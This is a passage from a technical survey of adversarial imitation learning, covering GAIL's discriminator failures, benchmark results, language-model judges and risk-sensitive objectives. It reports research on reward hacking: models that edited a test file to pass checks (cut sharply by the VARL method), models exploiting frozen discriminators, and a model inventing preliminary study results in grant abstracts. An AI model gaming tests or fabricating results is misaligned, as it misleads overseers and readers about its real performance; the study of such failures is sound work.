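A discriminator can also be accurate by relying on features irrelevant to the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm to lift a red block, using camera images and 100 human demonstrations. GAIL could do this, but failed when they added two irrelevant blocks to the table. The discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. It could therefore identify the learner from the first frame, before the arm had moved, and the learner could do nothing to change that classification.

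The problem gets worse as the learner improves. Early on, the discriminator can recognize the learner by its clumsy movement, but once the learner moves like the expert, only irrelevant differences remain. To check this explanation, Żołna and colleagues started the learner's training episodes from block positions in the demonstrations, so that the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell the learner from the expert. The learner's performance improved greatly.

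Generic regularisation can't solve this, because any input that shows the discriminator where the red block is also shows it the other blocks. If the irrelevant cue is simpler than the relevant one, strong regularisation may even favour it. Żołna and colleagues instead used the first ten frames of each episode, which contain almost no purposeful behaviour. Whenever the discriminator distinguished expert from learner on those frames at least as well as chance, they reversed its training objective on them so that it would unlearn the cues it was using. They also stopped episodes soon after the learner began to succeed, so that success stayed rare in the learner's data and the discriminator could still associate success with the expert.

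With the extra blocks, this method scored about 180 out of 200, compared with about 30 without the ten-frame constraint. Both versions randomly distorted the training images, and without these distortions the full method scored about 10. The method also depends on someone knowing which observations are uninformative. Early frames suit a lifting task, but they would not reveal a misleading cue that appears only later.

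*DecompGAIL* (2025) reports that, in traffic, a discriminator judging one simulated car can be misled by irrelevant interactions between its neighbours, or between those neighbours and the road. Gradient penalties helped the older method modestly but reduced the overall realism of the new one, which was designed to remove such interactions. The paper attributes this to the sharp boundaries that define collisions and leaving the road. A smooth discriminator has trouble distinguishing a 1 cm gap between two cars from a 1 cm overlap, although only the overlap is a collision.

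### Oscillation and forgetting

The learner and the discriminator can also oscillate. Suppose the expert turns left or right equally often and the learner turns left 60% of the time. The discriminator gradually increases the penalty on left turns, and the learner makes fewer of them. When the learner reaches 50%, the discriminator still reflects the learner's earlier behaviour, so the penalty remains too high and the learner drops below 50%.

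The size of the overshoot depends on how quickly the discriminator responds. If the policy and discriminator follow their gradients continuously at the same rate, a linear approximation gives a low point of 49.6% left turns. If the discriminator learns at a tenth of that rate, the low point is 45% and the next peak is 52%.

*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) used control theory to reduce these swings. It added a term $-k(D - \frac{1}{2})$ to the discriminator's rate of change, which pulls the discriminator's output towards one half. In the example with the slow discriminator, setting $k = 14$ removes the overshoot. On five simulated robots, with four demonstrations each, the practical version of C-GAIL converged faster and oscillated less than the method it modified.

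Luo and colleagues also proved that the entropy term stops GAIL from settling at the expert's policy, because it shifts the learner towards randomness. Most of Ho and Ermon's experiments had no entropy term, so this can't explain oscillation in them. Luo and colleagues' stability proof covers only a simplified one-step problem, and their full controller needs the expert's action probabilities, which a real learner does not have.

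Forgetting is a related problem. If the discriminator trains only on the latest batch, it may stop recognising mistakes that the learner stopped making long ago. The learner can then return to them without a penalty until the discriminator learns them again. A replay buffer prevents this by keeping old behaviour in the training data. Suppose the learner now matches the expert, but 90% of the buffer comes from earlier policies that never visited the expert's state-action pairs. The best discriminator outputs 0.09 for the expert's pairs and 1 for the old mistakes, so the mistakes are still penalised.

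The drawback is that the discriminator now compares the expert with a mixture of past policies. If the learner turns left too often now but turned right too often earlier, the mixture may look correct. Reweighting old data by how likely the current policy is to produce it would fix this in principle. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* worked well without the weights, which it left out because they are hard to estimate and can make updates noisy.

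### The 2021 ablation study

By 2021, researchers had modified GAIL in so many ways that it was hard to know which changes mattered. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices, including four reinforcement learning algorithms and seven ways to regularise the discriminator. They trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks, five with simulated walking or running robots and five with a robot hand. For each task they used 11 demonstrations, keeping every twentieth state-action pair.

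The study set the choices at random and independently, then evaluated each option by its 95th percentile score. This is roughly the best score someone could expect from choosing that option and trying 13 random settings of everything else. Scores were averaged over all of training, so they favoured methods that learned quickly.

Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall, but dropout and weight decay, two standard techniques from supervised learning, did about as well as the gradient penalty. On the four easier robots, agents performed excellently with no explicit regulariser. This seems to contradict Blondé and colleagues, who had found the penalty indispensable on the same robots. The learning rate may explain much of the difference. Without a regulariser, the discriminator worked best at a rate of $10^{-6}$, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. Orsini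 and colleagues suspect that such slow learning itself acts as a regulariser. Blondé and colleagues later pointed out that dropout and weight decay also make a network smoother, though less directly than a gradient penalty.

In the study, rescaling the observations often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm, and it could help or hurt depending on the task. Off-policy algorithms needed much less interaction with the environment than PPO, and the discriminator worked best with the largest possible replay buffer. Starting from a cloned policy helped very little on most tasks, although Ho and Ermon had expected it to speed up learning considerably. The cloned policy usually deteriorated quickly because the untrained discriminator and critic provided poor training signals.

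The results also depended on who gave the demonstrations. AIRL's reward was the best choice for demonstrations from trained agents, and GAIL's was the best for those from people. Human demonstrations also needed more regularisation and smaller discriminators, perhaps because people have more quirks for a discriminator to memorise. Only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, had human data. In both, people could stop when they thought the task was finished, but the learner always had to run for 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible. Even so, the finding is a concern because researchers mostly test these methods on demonstrations from trained agents.

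### How fast the discriminator should learn

Recent papers differ on whether to slow the discriminator down. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies adversarial training to language models, speeds it up, out of concern that a discriminator updated only once per policy step falls behind and gives a noisy reward that the policy can exploit. The method therefore takes several discriminator steps for each policy step, keeps replay buffers of both expert and generated reasoning, and clips the reward for each token (a word or part of a word) to a fixed range. *Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations* (2025) uses five discriminator updates for each policy update and a gradient penalty.

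These choices fit the ablation study. A discriminator that learns slowly lags behind the policy, while one that learns quickly may separate the policy's samples from the demonstrations too well. A gradient penalty or clipped rewards reduce the risk of learning quickly, so the discriminator can safely learn faster. In Orsini and colleagues' experiments, the very low learning rate helped only when nothing else constrained the inside of the network. With the other regularisers, the rate made little difference.

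*NEAR* criticises the use of a reward that changes during training. In one experiment, the rewards still varied widely when the policy was frozen and only the discriminator continued to train. *NEAR* proposes basing the reward on an energy function instead of the classifier.

Stable training does not guarantee a good policy either. *KlaskTron-IL* (November 2026) is a benchmark that tests imitation on a game in which a player moves a peg to hit a ball. Its GAIL setup froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy rose too high. Accuracy stayed between 55% and 60% over about 5 million steps, which suggested that the learner had nearly matched the expert, but the learner played badly. The discriminator saw only one moment of play at a time, so it could judge positions but not how play developed. It had correctly learned that experts stay close to the ball, because the reward used to train the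 expert included a term for doing so.

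## How closely the learned policy imitates its expert

Because the discriminator's accuracy is an unreliable guide, researchers usually score the finished policy on a true reward withheld during training. They count the imitation as good if the policy's average reward is close to the expert's. This measures imitation only indirectly, since two simulated robots can run equally fast with different gaits, and a learner that scores well above its expert is not copying it exactly. The scores below are rewards, so higher is better.

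### The 2016 benchmark

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. In Cartpole, one of the easiest, the state is 4 numbers and the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In Humanoid, the hardest, the state is 376 numbers and the policy outputs 17 numbers at every step to make a figure walk. For each task, they trained an expert with TRPO on the true cost function, then recorded demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each.

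*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* compares GAIL with behavioural cloning and two forms of apprenticeship learning, one using Abbeel and Ng's class of cost functions and the other using Syed and Schapire's. Behavioural cloning was trained on 70% of the recorded state-action pairs until its error on the remaining 30% stopped falling. All the methods used the same policy network architecture. The apprenticeship methods were given exactly as much interaction with the environment as GAIL, and behavioural cloning was given none.

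These are the average rewards with the fewest and the most demonstrations that Ho and Ermon tried on each task:

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning, fewest | GAIL, fewest | Cloning, most | GAIL, most | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 to 10 | 72 | 200 | 177 | 200 | 200 |
| Acrobot | 1 to 10 | −131 | −77 | −95 | −79 | −75 |
| Mountain Car | 1 to 10 | −137 | −102 | −123 | −101 | −99 |
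| Reacher | 4 to 18 | −11 | −67 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 to 25 | −494 | 4,516 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 to 25 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 to 25 | 32 | 4,878 | 1,599 | 6,832 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 to 25 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 3,235 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 to 240 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |

On HalfCheetah, GAIL with 4 demonstrations scored higher than cloning with 25. On Humanoid, GAIL reached the expert's level with 80 demonstrations, while cloning with 240 closed about 59% of the gap between a random policy's score and the expert's. With 4 demonstrations on Walker and Ant, GAIL was weaker, closing roughly three quarters of that gap.

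Abbeel and Ng's class of cost functions did as well as GAIL on Cartpole and Mountain Car. On Humanoid, though, both apprenticeship methods scored between about 5,100 and 5,400 however many demonstrations they had, which suggests that the class of cost functions limited their performance.

Cloning did better than GAIL on Reacher, in which a robot arm moves its tip to a target. With 4 demonstrations, GAIL did worse than a random policy, which scores −43. With 11, both methods scored about −6. With 18, cloning was ahead again, although a small entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to −5.0. Ho and Ermon do not explain the result. A likely reason is that Reacher runs are short and the arm can't fall over, so a small error has few later consequences that GAIL could learn about through practice.

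Some of the smaller differences may be noise. On the four tasks at the top of the table, Ho and Ermon averaged over seven trained policies, but on the other five, each figure comes from 50 runs of a single policy. Cloning on Walker scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations and 1,264 with 18, and extra data should not lower the score that much. The large gaps at 4 demonstrations are more convincing because they recur across robots.

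Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, repeated part of the comparison with 64 demonstrations and three training runs per method:

| Task | Cloning | GAIL | Li and colleagues' method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,451 | 3,609 |
| Walker | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,170 | 4,637 |
| Humanoid | 343 | 1,614 | 5,816 | 5,885 |

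GAIL again beat cloning on all three robots, but on Humanoid it reached only 27% of the expert's reward. The two studies used different experts and may have used different amounts of training, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, GAIL's lead over cloning has been more consistent across the studies than its perfect score on Humanoid. Li and colleagues' method is also adversarial, but it learns a model of the environment and uses it to plan, which seems to matter most on the hardest task.

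### When practice can replace demonstrations

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, set out to explain how adversarial imitation can match an expert from as little as one demonstration. They analysed a version that measures mismatch by total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute differences between two distributions, on simplified tasks modelled on locomotion. With $|S|$ states and $N$ demonstrations, the learner's shortfall in total reward is at most of order

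$$\min\Big\{1,\ \sqrt{|S|/N}\Big\}$$

The bound on the reward a learner loses does not depend on the length of the task. If each step gives a reward of at most 1, a learner with a single demonstration loses at most about 1 unit of reward, whether the task lasts 50 steps or 1,000.

To see why this is possible, suppose that any wrong action makes a robot fall and that it can't get up. Halfway through a run, the robot reaches a position that no demonstration covers. Cloning has no data there, so its choice of action is a guess. A learner that practises will find that most actions leave the robot on the floor, where the expert never is, and that one leads back to states the expert visits. To match the expert's later states, it must choose that action. The last step is the only one where a wrong action has no later consequences, which fits a loss of about 1.

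The argument depends on mistakes having lasting and visible effects, so it supports few conclusions about tasks in which a wrong action leads to nearly the same states as the right one.

### The case for cloning

Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning with the logarithmic loss takes a simple form when the expert is deterministic. Let $R$ be the largest possible total reward, $N_\Pi$ the number of policies that the learner can represent and $n$ the number of demonstrations. The shortfall is then at most of order

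$$\frac{R\,\log N_\Pi}{n}$$

With $\log N_\Pi = 20$ and 200 demonstrations, the bound is about 10% of the available reward for a task of any length. The guarantee assumes the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. If each time step needs its own policy, the bound is larger by a factor of the task's length.

They also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, consulting the expert during training cannot improve on cloning, even in simple environments. The theorem covers interactive learners such as DAgger and measures their efficiency by the number of episodes they use. GAIL's practice episodes don't require the expert, so the theorem doesn't directly establish how much they help.

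Li and colleagues addressed that question. They scaled total reward to lie between 0 and 1 and compared the numbers of demonstrations that guarantee a shortfall of at most $\epsilon$. In the following table, $N_R$ is the number of reward functions the adversarial learner considers and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the total reward. The entries keep only the leading terms and ignore constants:

| Expert | Environment | Cloning | Adversarial imitation |
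|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random or deterministic | $\sigma^2\log N_\Pi/\epsilon^2$ | $\sigma^2\log N_R/\epsilon^2$ |
| Deterministic | Random | $\log N_\Pi/\epsilon$ | $\sigma^2\log N_R/\epsilon^2$ |
| Deterministic | Deterministic | $\log N_\Pi/\epsilon$ | $\log N_R/\epsilon$ |

Behavioral cloning uses demonstrations to identify the expert's policy among all the policies it can represent. The adversarial learner can learn how the environment works by interacting with it, so it needs demonstrations only to find which rewards distinguish its policy from the expert's. It therefore needs fewer demonstrations than cloning when the possible rewards are much simpler than the possible policies. If there is only one candidate reward, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations.

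Cloning has the advantage when the expert is deterministic but the environment is not. If a driver always brakes at the same spot on an icy road, one recording is enough to copy the action. An adversarial learner matches visits to states as well as actions, so it also needs to estimate how often the driver skids there, which takes many recordings. Suppose $\log N_\Pi = 1{,}000$, $\log N_R = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. For a shortfall of 0.1, the formulas give 10,000 demonstrations for cloning and 250 for adversarial imitation. For a shortfall of 0.001, they give 1 million for cloning and 2.5 million for adversarial imitation.

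These guarantees apply to Li and colleagues' model-based algorithm, which explores its environment systematically, and not to GAIL. They also don't explain the 2016 results very well. Ho and Ermon's discriminator had the same architecture as their policy, so there is no obvious reason to think its cost functions were simpler than the policies. Xu and colleagues' account seems a better fit for robots that fall over.

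*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* gives another reason to practise. When small deviations can grow by themselves, as when a walking figure starts to lean, no method that learns only from recordings can always avoid errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. The paper also offers evidence that cloning can avoid these errors if the expert's recorded behaviour is varied enough, so demonstrations that include wobbles and recoveries may be more useful to cloning than steady ones.

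### Synthetic experts and people

Much of the experimental evidence on both sides comes from experts that were programs. Ho and Ermon recorded TRPO policies, and Foster and colleagues also used experts trained by reinforcement learning. Such an expert chooses its actions from the same state the learner receives, so a similar network can probably reproduce it, which Foster and colleagues' theorem requires. Human experts, by contrast, react to things outside the recorded state, remember what happened earlier and change their minds.

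Orsini and colleagues found in an ablation study that different settings worked better for human demonstrations than for artificial ones, and concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones. The benchmark scores above are therefore better evidence of how well the method imitates programs than of how well it imitates people.

### Language models as policies

Text is a plentiful source of human demonstrations, and since 2025 several groups have used adversarial imitation to train large language models. The prompt is the state, the model's complete answer is the action, and the episode ends after that answer. A second language model, usually called a judge or critic, is the discriminator.

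When an episode has only one step, the occupancy measure is the probability of each prompt times the probability of each answer to it. The learner doesn't control the prompts, so matching the expert means giving each answer to a prompt as often as the expert would. One can also treat each token as an action and the text before it as the state, with the judge's score arriving at the end.

Training still needs reinforcement learning, even though no environment comes between the learner and the judge, because sampling a token is not differentiable. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If four answers receive 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, their adjusted rewards are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the first answer more likely and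 the last one less likely.

Adversarial training is especially appealing for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Collections of expert answers seldom include the reasoning behind them, so cloning them teaches a model to state a result without working it out. A discriminator can score the final answer alone, which lets the model learn its own way of reaching it. A robot can similarly learn through practice how to return to its path.

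The main alternative is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program called a verifier checks each answer, for example by running tests on code. It works well but requires a task whose answers a program can check.

Recent methods differ in what the judge receives and whether they also need a verifier. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which copies a proprietary model from its responses. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduced RARO, which teaches a model to reason from expert answers. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) introduced VARL, which combines a judge with a verifier. The most recent method is reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), from *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman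 and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | What the judge receives | Verifier needed? |
|---|---|---|
| GAD | The prompt and one response | No |
| RARO | The question, the expert's answer and the learner's answer | No |
| VARL | The prompt and chosen features of one answer | Yes |
| RAL | The prompt and one final answer | No |

### Copying a proprietary model

Chi and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the expert and smaller open models as learners. They collected its responses to 200,000 prompts from real chat users. Their discriminator $D$ gives each response a score instead of a probability, and they trained it to minimise

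$$-\log\,\text{sigmoid}\big(D(\text{expert's response}) - D(\text{learner's response})\big)$$

This loss depends only on how much higher the expert's response scores than the learner's response to the same prompt. The learner's reward is the score of its own response. When Chi and colleagues tried an ordinary classification loss instead, the result for their smallest Qwen model fell from 48.9 to 47.9. Cloning gave 47.5.

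Those figures are ratings by another language model, GPT-4o, on held-out prompts. GPT-4o rated a learner with 14 billion parameters 50.0 before training, 50.6 after cloning and 52.1 after GAD, and it rated GPT-5-Chat itself 51.7. On Dolly, a set of prompts from a different source, cloning lowered the same learner's rating from 49.1 to 48.2 and GAD raised it to 50.4. The differences are small, and Chi and colleagues chose which version of each model to report partly by its GPT-4o rating. But human raters also chose GAD more than half the time in almost every comparison.

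Which method copied GPT-5-Chat more closely depends on the measure. The cloned learner shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than the GAD learner did, but received lower ratings. Chi and colleagues take this to mean that cloning memorises local wording, while adversarial training picks up the overall style.

They began by cloning the expert's responses and training the discriminator on the same data. When they skipped this initial discriminator training, a 7-billion-parameter learner scored 49.0, slightly below plain cloning, instead of 50.8. An untrained discriminator had also spoiled cloned policies in Orsini and colleagues' robot experiments.

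### Learning to reason without a verifier

In RARO, one language model plays both the learner and the critic. The critic reasons about two answers to the same question, one from the expert and one from the learner, then either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The learner receives a reward of 1 if the critic picks the learner's answer and a smaller reward for a tie. Without the tie option, the critic has to guess between equally good answers, which adds noise to the learner's reward.

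Cai and colleagues tested RARO on a number puzzle, mathematics and poetry. In the puzzle, the model combines four whole numbers to make 24. For poetry, GPT-5 compared each poem with an expert's, and the table gives the share of comparisons that the model won:

| Training | Number puzzle | Mathematics | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Cloning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
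| Verifiable rewards | 57.7% | 66.2% | not applicable |

The puzzle results are for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and the others for one with 7 billion. RARO nearly matched the verifier on the puzzle but was well behind it in mathematics. Puzzle answers are easier to check, since anyone can add up four numbers, whereas checking a mathematical answer may mean solving the problem.

The RARO model's accuracy on the puzzle also rose when it had more tokens for reasoning, from 33% with 256 tokens to 61% with 4,096, while the cloned model stayed at 41%. Cai and colleagues report that the RARO model had learned to try a combination and go back if the total was too high.

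RARO's critic compares the learner's answer with the expert's, so in mathematics it can check whether their results agree, which a judge of single answers cannot do. This check partly verifies the learner's answer. Without the paired comparison, a small model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 41.3% to 36.9%, and without a replay buffer of old answers it fell to 35.4%.

### Judges that stand in for verifiers

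RAL gives its judge the prompt and one final answer, without the reasoning. The judge outputs a single letter, and the probability it assigns to the letter for "reference" is the learner's entire reward. Bou and colleagues and Damani and colleagues use this probability rather than its logarithm because it always lies between 0 and 1, while the logarithm is unbounded and can make updates erratic.

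Consider the task of multiplying two four-digit numbers. The reference answers are always right. If the learner is right with probability $p$, the best possible judge gives a correct product a probability of

$$D_E = \frac{1}{1+p}$$

of being a reference, and a wrong product a probability of 0. For a learner that is right half the time, the rewards are 0.67 and 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so these have the same effect as a verifier's 1 and 0. On a task with one right answer, an ideal judge is therefore as good as a verifier, even if nobody tells it the rules of multiplication. A real judge has to be able to recognise a wrong product, which is presumably why its size matters.

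Bou and colleagues ran RAL on three tasks, using the verifier only for evaluation. Besides multiplication, they used Countdown-Code, in which the model writes a small Python program that combines given numbers to reach a target. A program that runs but fails its test earns 0.2, and one that passes earns 1. The third task was to derive a molecule's formula from SMILES, a text notation for its structure.

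| Training | Multiplication, accuracy | Countdown-Code, average reward | Molecular formulas, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.5% | 0.449 | 94.5% |
| Verifiable rewards | 93.8% | 0.858 | 67.9% |
| RAL, judge the same size as the learner | 86.1% | 0.718 | 77.3% |
| RAL, larger judge | 94.9% | 0.878 | 81.6% |

For multiplication, the larger judges had 4 billion parameters and the learner had 0.6 billion. For the other two tasks, the larger judges had 32 billion and the learners had 1.7 and 8 billion. On Countdown-Code, small judges stopped improving the learner or made it worse as training went on. A 14-billion-parameter judge came close to the verifier, and the 32-billion-parameter judge overtook the verifier after 4,000 steps. The larger judges' scores also tracked more closely how wrong an answer was.

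RAL's leads over the verifier in multiplication and Countdown-Code are within the margin of error, and Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer than the methods they compared it with. The results show that a capable judge can match a verifier given enough computation, but they don't show that using a judge takes less computation where a verifier exists.

RAL's clear lead over the verifier on molecular formulas may come from its graded scores. When every answer in a group is wrong, a verifier gives them all 0 and the model learns nothing from that group, but a judge can still score the closest answer higher. Cloning beat both by a wide margin on this task, perhaps because the task needs less explicit reasoning. Cloning almost completely failed at multiplication, where a model can hardly produce the digits without working them out.

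### Combining a judge with a verifier

A verifier checks only whether an answer is right, not how the model got there. Damani and colleagues used 22,000 corrections by human programmers to train models to fix bugs. Models trained only on whether the code passed its tests tended to rewrite whole functions, despite instructions not to. VARL multiplies the verifier's score by the judge's probability that a person wrote the answer, so a wrong answer scores zero and a correct one scores higher if it looks human. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping the edits about as small as human ones.

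VARL was also used for stories, with a language model's preference in place of a verifier. It raised the share of comparisons that the model's stories won against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the preference alone won slightly more often but made the stories alike. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. An adversarial judge discourages this sameness because anything too common in the learner's stories helps the judge recognise them.

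The judge in that experiment received short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full text instead, it relied heavily on length, and the learner's stories swung between long and short during training.

Damani and colleagues used their version of Countdown-Code to test whether a judge can protect against a faulty verifier. The model could cheat by editing the file containing the test, and a tenth of the demonstrations included this cheating. Models trained by cloning and then on the test alone cheated over 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the cloned model. VARL cut this to 1% and raised true accuracy from about 20% to 60%. Cheating appeared early in VARL's training, then almost vanished. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating was common, the judge came to treat it as a sign that an output was from the learner.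 This protection would be weaker if most of the demonstrations also included cheating.

With the judge's score as the only reward, their models' accuracy hardly improved on bug fixing or Countdown-Code. Bou and colleagues later got good results on Countdown-Code from a judge alone. The judge's size can't fully explain the difference, since RAL did much better than cloning even with a judge the same size as the learner. The two groups also used different base models and demonstrations, and nobody has yet determined which difference matters.

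### Frozen judges and grant proposals

The discriminator has to keep training along with the model. When Chi and colleagues froze theirs, the model began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the expert's. Bou and colleagues asked a model to write research abstracts and rewarded it whenever a fixed discriminator, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified its abstract as a real biomedical one. By the end, 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. With a discriminator that kept training, the model wrote varied biomedical abstracts instead, although the prompt never mentioned biomedicine.

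Bou and colleagues' most demanding test was writing abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from their titles alone. The learner had 32 billion parameters and the judge had 235 billion. People who had a biomedical PhD, or were studying for one, saw a real and a generated abstract for the same title and tried to pick out the generated one. A perfect imitation would fool them half the time. They were wrong in 55% of comparisons (±9 points) for RAL, 44% for the same model before training, 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 27% for Claude Opus 5.

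Five language models, given the same choice, were wrong less often than the human experts. They erred in 35% of comparisons for RAL on average and in at most 4% for any other system. The generated abstracts must therefore still differ from real ones in ways the experts missed.

The abstracts also contain claims that nobody has tested. One abstract fooled all five language models and most of the human experts. It describes preliminary studies in which a new kidney treatment worked better in mice than the most advanced drug in development. The model was given only the title, so it made the studies up. Real grant abstracts often report preliminary results, and a judge that compares only the text cannot reward true results over invented ones.

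## Why the objective is risk-neutral

The robot scores in the previous section are averages over many runs, and an average can hide rare disasters. A walking robot that falls badly once in fifty runs may earn nearly the same average reward as one that never falls. GAIL's objective is also built on averages, which may limit how well it can distinguish two such robots.

### Measures of risk

Let $C$ be the total cost of one run. It varies because the starting state, the policy's actions and the environment's transitions are all random. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the reward itself may be random, for example when it comes from noisy human judgements. A risk-neutral comparison of policies uses only the expected total, $\mathbb{E}[C]$. Other measures also take account of how the totals are spread:

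- The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, $\mathbb{E}[(C - \mathbb{E}[C])^2]$.
- The *value at risk* (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the smallest number that the cost stays at or below on at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of runs.
- The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs.
- The *entropic risk measure* is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta C}]$. It is close to the mean when $\beta$ is near zero, and gives more weight to high costs as $\beta$ grows.

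Suppose policy A costs 10 on every run, while policy B costs 0 on 90% of runs and 100 on the other 10%:

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| Variance | 0 | 900 |
| VaR, worst 20% | 10 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 10 | 50 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 10 | 100 |
| Entropic risk, $\beta = 0.01$ | 10 | 15.9 |

Variance counts unusually low costs as well as unusually high ones. A policy with a cost of 20 on 90% of runs and −80 on the rest also has a mean of 10 and a variance of 900, although its rare outcome is a good one. VaR, in contrast, ignores everything beyond its threshold. At the 20% level it makes policy B look better than policy A, and it would still do so if B's bad runs had a cost of a million.

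CVaR includes the whole tail. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use a formula that also works when the costs jump from one value to another:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\nu \; \nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - \nu,\, 0)\big]$$

The VaR is always a minimising value of $\nu$. For policy B at the 20% level, $\nu = 0$ and the formula gives $0 + 5 \times 10 = 50$.

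Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, prefer CVaR to VaR partly because CVaR is convex, which makes it much easier to optimise. The VaR of a sum can also exceed the sum of the VaRs. Suppose two independent costs each have a 4% chance of being 100 and are otherwise 0. At the 5% level each has a VaR of 0, but their sum has a VaR of 100, because there is a 7.8% chance that at least one of them is 100. The CVaR of a sum never exceeds the sum of the CVaRs. Brown and colleagues write $\alpha = 0.95$ for the worst 5% of outcomes, which is $\alpha = 0.05$ in the notation used here.

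### What the occupancy measure leaves out

GAIL looks for the policy that minimises $D_{JS}(\rho_\pi, \rho_{\pi_E}) - \lambda H(\pi)$. The first term depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure $\rho_\pi$. Ho and Ermon show that the same is true of the entropy of a Markovian policy, because its action probabilities can be computed from $\rho_\pi$. The whole objective is therefore a function of $\rho_\pi$. The occupancy measure determines the expected total of every cost that adds up over the steps of a run, but not how the totals vary from run to run.

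The variance shows what is missing. It requires the average of the squared total, which contains a product for every pair of time steps $t$ and $u$:

$$\mathbb{E}[C^2] = \sum_t\sum_u \gamma^{t+u}\;\mathbb{E}\big[c(s_t,a_t)\,c(s_u,a_u)\big]$$

Computing these products requires knowing how often two state-action pairs occur in the same run, but the occupancy measure only records how often each state-action pair occurs on its own.

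Two people each drive many 100-second trips along a straight, empty road. The state never changes, and in each second the driver looks either at the road, at a cost of 0, or at a phone, at a cost of 1. The first driver looks at the phone in a random 2% of all seconds. The second looks at it throughout 2% of trips and never on the others. Both spend 2% of their time looking at the phone, so they have the same occupancy measure. Without discounting, both have an expected cost of 2 per trip. But the variance of the cost per trip is 1.96 for the first driver and 196 for the second, and the average cost of the worst 5% of trips is 5.4 for the first and 40 for the second.

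A GAIL learner with no memory that imitates the second driver ends up driving like the first. Here the learner avoids the expert's worst trips, which is an improvement, but matching occupancy measures does not systematically make outcomes more or less variable.

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to whether averaging or scoring comes first. Let $d$ be the record of visits from a single run, and let $F$ score how far a record is from the expert's. Imitation objectives average the visits over infinitely many runs, then score the average, $F(\mathbb{E}[d])$. One could instead score each run and average the scores, $\mathbb{E}[F(d)]$. For an ordinary expected cost, the order makes no difference because $F$ is linear. For a convex measure of mismatch, such as squared distance, $F(\mathbb{E}[d])$ can be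 much smaller than $\mathbb{E}[F(d)]$ because opposite errors in different runs cancel out before scoring.

Mutti and colleagues also bound how much worse a policy can do on average over $n$ runs if it was optimised for infinitely many. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the possible shortfall is greatest when people judge a policy by a single run. Their example is a robot trained in a simulator and assessed on one episode in the real world.

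Scoring single runs does not solve the problem on its own, as the earlier two-state task shows. Its coin-tossing expert either always stays or always goes, and a Markovian policy that stays with probability 10/11 has the same occupancy measure. Suppose $F$ is the squared distance from the expert's average visits (rescaled to sum to 1), so lower is better. Single runs then have an average score of 0.455 for the expert and 0.173 for the Markovian policy. The Markovian policy scores better than the expert itself because the expert's individual runs never look like its average.

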